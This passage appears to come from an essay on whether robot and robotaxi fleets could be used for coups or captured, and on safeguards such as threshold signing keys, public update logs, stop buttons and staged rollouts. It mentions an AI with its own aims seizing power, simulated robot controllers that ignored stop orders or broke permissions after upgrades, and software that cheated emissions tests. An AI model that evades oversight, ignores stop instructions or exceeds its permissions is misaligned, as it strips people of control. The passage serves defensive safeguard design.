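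Most of these robots would make poor soldiers. Only 13% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went into manufacturing and 5% into logistics, according to 杨 (2026) in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*. Unitree's best-selling robot, the G1, is about 1.3 metres tall and weighs about 35 kg, so an adult could push it over. Stanford's *Robotics* (2026) lists cost, technical complexity, energy efficiency, safety and the quality of training data as obstacles to wider use. Cars are heavier and far more numerous. They can block roads and injure people, but they can't guard a prisoner or occupy a ministry.

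**Charging and networks.** If each robot works for *u* hours and then charges for *c* hours, a fleet can keep only *u*/(*u* + *c*) of its robots on duty at a time. The G1 runs for about two hours, so if it also needs two hours to charge, that is half the fleet. The people who run power stations and mobile networks therefore have some ability to refuse service, as Sprint's staff had in 2015. But they might need hours to act, and a car can drive a long way on one charge. Software already in a machine can also keep working without a connection, as the locks on Newag's trains did.

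Rivalry between manufacturers limits how many robots any one company can control, since Agibot's chief executive can't command Unitree's robots. But it offers little protection against a government that can give orders to all of them. Agibot and Unitree, both Chinese, make most of the world's new humanoids, and Chinese makers together accounted for more than 97% of shipments in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

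The third premise therefore fails for civilian robots today. They can't replace the soldiers and officials a coup needs. A car fleet could still help people inside the state who were already attempting a coup, such as by keeping troops loyal to the government off the roads. Robots' battery life and strength will probably improve within a few years, and safeguards take years to build, so today's limits are a poor reason to delay them.

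There is also an objection to the fourth premise. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the leader of such a coup would have to trust the AI, because it would be hard to use people to control it at the same time. If the AI had aims of its own, the leader would have made it easy for the AI to take power instead. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but not a careless one. A leader who relied on someone else's fleet would also depend on whoever could update it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* draws here on Milan Svolik's work on why rulers both need and fear their own security forces. AI increases what a state can do but makes its ruler more dependent on suppliers.

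The same paper is mostly about a slower loss of control, in which officials still sign the orders but have few real choices left. This could happen in a city where one robotaxi company carried most passengers. The mayor could still order the cars off the streets, but might not dare to if half the city had no other way to get to work.

### What each safeguard can stop

No safeguard blocks every route across a whole fleet, and most depend on somebody who could remove them.

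| Safeguard | Routes it can block | Who could remove it | Present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent keyholders | Owner, insiders, attacker | The manufacturer, unless outsiders hold enough root keys | Standards support it, but no major carmaker is known to give outsiders a deciding key |
| Public log of updates | Secret updates by any route | The manufacturer | Some phones, but no known car or robot fleet |
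| Limits built into the machine | All four if physical, fewer if in software | The designer of the next model, or whoever signs updates | Common |
| Local stop control | All four, for one machine | The designer, if regulators allow it | Standard on factory robots |
| Independent directors | Owner, insiders | Whoever controls the votes | Common, but rarely with a say over updates |
| Trust or government special share | Owner, hostile buyer | Trustees, the government or a court | A few large companies |
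| Whistleblower protection | Owner, insiders | Legislators | American vehicle safety law, among others |
| Outside audit | Insiders, attacker, sometimes the owner | The regulator, or the company if the audit is voluntary | Update systems in Europe and Japan |
| Several suppliers | Any route that runs through one company | The buyer | Some large buyers |

To get the full benefit of a rule that requires three of five keys to send an update, a manufacturer could give some of the keys to an insurer, a safety institute or a large customer, whose staff it can't dismiss. None of these outside keyholders would need the power to send an update alone.

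A public log would make it much harder to send an update in secret. The manufacturer adds the hash of every update to a list that it can extend but not rewrite, and each machine installs only software on the list. If the list is a Merkle tree, in which hashes are combined in pairs until a single one represents the whole list, a machine needs only about 20 hashes to confirm one entry among a million, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. If a manufacturer sent special software to one journalist's car, an unexplained entry would appear in the public log. Google publishes such a log for the system software of its Pixel phones. But the public can't tell from a hash what an update does, and a log of updates wouldn't include remote commands.

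Many proposals for limits inside the machine come from *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND. The paper warns that an adversary with highly capable AI may one day be able to take control of millions of robots with a single software update. It suggests giving each robot only the abilities its job requires, so a gardening robot would be slow and a robot for elderly care would have a weak grip. A software update cannot make a weak motor stronger, but anyone with the signing keys can change a speed limit set in software, as DJI did with its no-fly zones.

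Vermeer and colleagues also suggest letting robots accept updates only at an authorised charging station, through a cable and while at rest. This would make a remote break-in harder and prevent an update from going wrong mid-task. It wouldn't stop an owner or insider, whose updates would arrive through the same cable. Urgent repairs would also have to wait for the next charge, so a robot that charges every two hours would get one the same day, while a car that charges once a week might wait six days.

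Some of the paper's other proposals create new ways to take control of robots. Vermeer and colleagues want robots to have a secure radio link for authorised human controllers and a receiver that can order a safe shutdown. A robot shutting down would give first priority to avoiding people, then to avoiding critical infrastructure, and then to moving to a safe place. These priorities are sensible, but whoever captured the transmitter could shut down every robot in range. Vermeer and colleagues concede that few, if any, restrictions on combinations of abilities are free of economic cost.

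A stop button that cuts power directly works even if the software has been captured, but someone has to be close enough to press it. Factories have relied on such buttons for decades. The Cybercab has no brake pedal, and the federal proposal of June 2026 would make it easier for other cars to go without one. Regulators could allow cars without a pedal and still require a button that stops the car safely without going through the driving software.

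Independent directors are a weak check on an owner with super-voting shares, who can replace them.

A trust can keep both heirs and buyers from taking control of a company. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of Bosch, the German car parts maker, but a separate trust holds about 93% of the votes, so nobody can buy control of Bosch on the stock market. This arrangement didn't guarantee good conduct. In 2019 Bosch paid a €90 million fine for lapses in supervision over engine control units that carmakers had used to cheat on emissions tests. The trust's members also choose their own successors, so outsiders would find it hard to remove members who behaved badly.

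Governments sometimes take a special share in a company, which lets them veto certain decisions. The United States got one in June 2025, when a Japanese company bought U.S. Steel, and officials said the share would protect national security. Three months later, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, but dropped the plan after the commerce secretary told its chief executive that the government would use the share to block it. Saving those jobs may have been a good idea, but the episode suggests that a veto justified for one purpose can quickly be used for another.

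Outside testers and a whistleblower helped expose the largest known misuse of vehicle software. Volkswagen had put software in about 11 million diesel cars that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of a few cars on ordinary roads and reported in May 2014 that two Volkswagens polluted far more there than in the laboratory. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee told Californian officials about the software, against supervisors' instructions, and the company admitted the cheating the next month. The testers detected the excess pollution without seeing the code, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to audit a trained model from outside. But the software had been on the road for years by then, and a rare or targeted behaviour would be much harder to find by testing a few cars.

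Since 2015, American law has offered rewards to people who report vehicle safety problems. NHTSA paid the first in 2021, giving more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer. An engineer who reported that an update favoured the owner's political allies might not qualify, because such favouritism isn't necessarily a safety defect.

Buying from several suppliers makes a city less likely to lose control of all its robots at once but more likely to lose control of some, while the average loss changes little. Suppose each company has a 1% chance of capture in a year, independently of the others. A city that buys all its robots from one company has a 1% chance of losing control of all of them. If it divides its order equally among four, the chance that at least one company is captured rises to about 3.9%, but each capture affects only a quarter of the robots. The chance of losing all of them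 falls to one in 100 million. In practice the companies won't be fully independent. Ruter's experts found security holes in an update platform that Yutong shared with other manufacturers, and a government could put pressure on several suppliers at once.

### Robots that kept the rules by standing still

Software limits also have to let the robot do its job, and two simulation studies by overlapping teams measured how well they do. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, built a safety layer that checked every movement of a simulated robot arm before it happened. They injected unsafe movements and tested the arm on six tasks, attempting each task 50 times with the layer on and 50 times with it off.

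On five of the tasks, the layer removed at least 98% of the violations, mostly by stopping the robot from moving. The researchers had placed a forbidden zone across the middle of the work area, and whenever the layer flagged a movement there, it cancelled the whole movement. This happened on 75% to 100% of the steps, depending on the task. With the layer on, the robot completed none of the tasks.

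That last result is weaker evidence against the layer than it seems, because the robot rarely completed the tasks even with the layer off. It succeeded at only one task, and then in only one attempt in 50. In four of the six tasks, untrained software was controlling the robot. The stronger finding is that counting only violations would have made the layer look nearly perfect. The sixth task needed two arms, but the layer monitored only one and removed only about 35% of the violations.

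Qin and colleagues also tested a check that compared each update with the current version over 30 trial runs and refused the update if its average score was more than 10% lower. The check stopped all 12 of the bad updates that the researchers had planted, but they caution that this was almost certain because they had made those updates bad enough to fail. It also refused 22.5% of the updates they hadn't tampered with, ranging from none in two of the four series of trials to half in another. Some of those refusals may have been correct, because the updates may really have been worse.

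The alternative was to release every update and return to the old version if performance dropped. That caught nine of the 12 bad updates but missed all three in one series. Both methods judge an update by how well the robot performs, so neither would catch one that did its normal work well and also obeyed a secret instruction.

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot still respects its permissions when its software changes. It compared four robot controller designs in simulated homes. In 25 scenarios, an upgrade during the task changed either the version of one of the robot's abilities or the robot's permissions.

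| Controller design | Noticed the upgrade | Rate of breaking permissions | Finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions it judges feasible | 68% | 28% | 100% |
| Aims only to finish the task | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Writes its own program as it goes | 40% | 47% | 100% |
| Checks permissions and versions | 100% | 0% | 80% |

In another 25 scenarios, a person told the robot to stop or change what it was doing. The first two designs never detected the instruction and finished every task. The third obeyed 40% of the time. The fourth always obeyed and finished 52% of its tasks, though the person presumably wanted it to abandon some of the others.

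The researchers used simplified stand-ins for the first and third designs. They also wrote the rules that the fourth design was built to follow, so its win is no surprise. But a buyer who checked only whether tasks were finished after an upgrade would have given three of the four designs perfect marks. The fourth design scored only 0.32 out of 1 for adapting its plans to the new version, so it followed the rules but didn't always find another way to do the work.

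### Urgent repairs and slow approvals

In July 2026 the Department of Transportation urged developers to fix driverless cars that get in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Spending a week reviewing a finished fix could mean another week of blocked fire engines, but if the company's owner has been captured, that week might be the only chance to stop a harmful update.

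Suppose an update needs signatures from any *k* of *n* keyholders. To send a harmful update, someone must win over *k* of them, and to block a repair, *n* − *k* + 1. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so making one kind of capture harder makes the other easier. Under a three-of-five rule, either takes three keyholders. Under a five-of-five rule, a harmful update takes all five, but one bribed or frightened keyholder can block a repair and leave a dangerous fault in every car.

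An outside body with a veto is an extreme case of this, because whoever captures it can block everything and might also trade approval for something else. For example, a government that controlled the veto could refuse a brake repair until the company added a way to track the government's critics. The dismissals at the Consumer Product Safety Commission show that the people who hold such a power can change within a day.

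A company could reduce the conflict by requiring more signatures for riskier orders. An order taking cars off one kind of road could need signatures from two of five keyholders and expire after three days unless four renewed it. Adding a function, removing a safety limit or disabling a large part of the fleet could need four signatures from the start. The keyholders could also sign a cautious fallback version of the software in advance, so that nobody would have to find them during an emergency. That version would have to leave the machines usable, because otherwise an attacker could use it to disable the fleet.

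Limiting how fast updates roll out would help with ordinary repairs. If an update went to 1% of the fleet immediately and the number of cars then doubled every six hours, it would reach them all in 42 hours. If someone stopped a harmful update after 12 hours, it would have reached about 4% of the fleet. In a fleet of two million, that is still 80,000 cars, but the other 1.9 million would not have received it. The machines themselves would have to enforce the pace, because anyone who controls the servers can ignore a schedule kept there. Each car could, for example, refuse an update until a randomly assigned time.

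An outside veto could have a time limit too, such as lapsing after seven days unless a judge extends it. A captured regulator could then delay a repair by at most a week unless a judge agreed to more, and the public would learn of the dispute in court. A captured owner could still wait out the week if the judge did nothing, so this works only where courts are independent and quick. The outside body should also have no power to send updates or commands, so that capturing it wouldn't give anyone control of the machines.

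A local stop control largely avoids the conflict, because a passenger who stops one car doesn't delay repairs to any other. But it can't protect a pedestrian in front of an empty robotaxi unless there is also a button on the outside, and any passer-by could use that button to strand the car.
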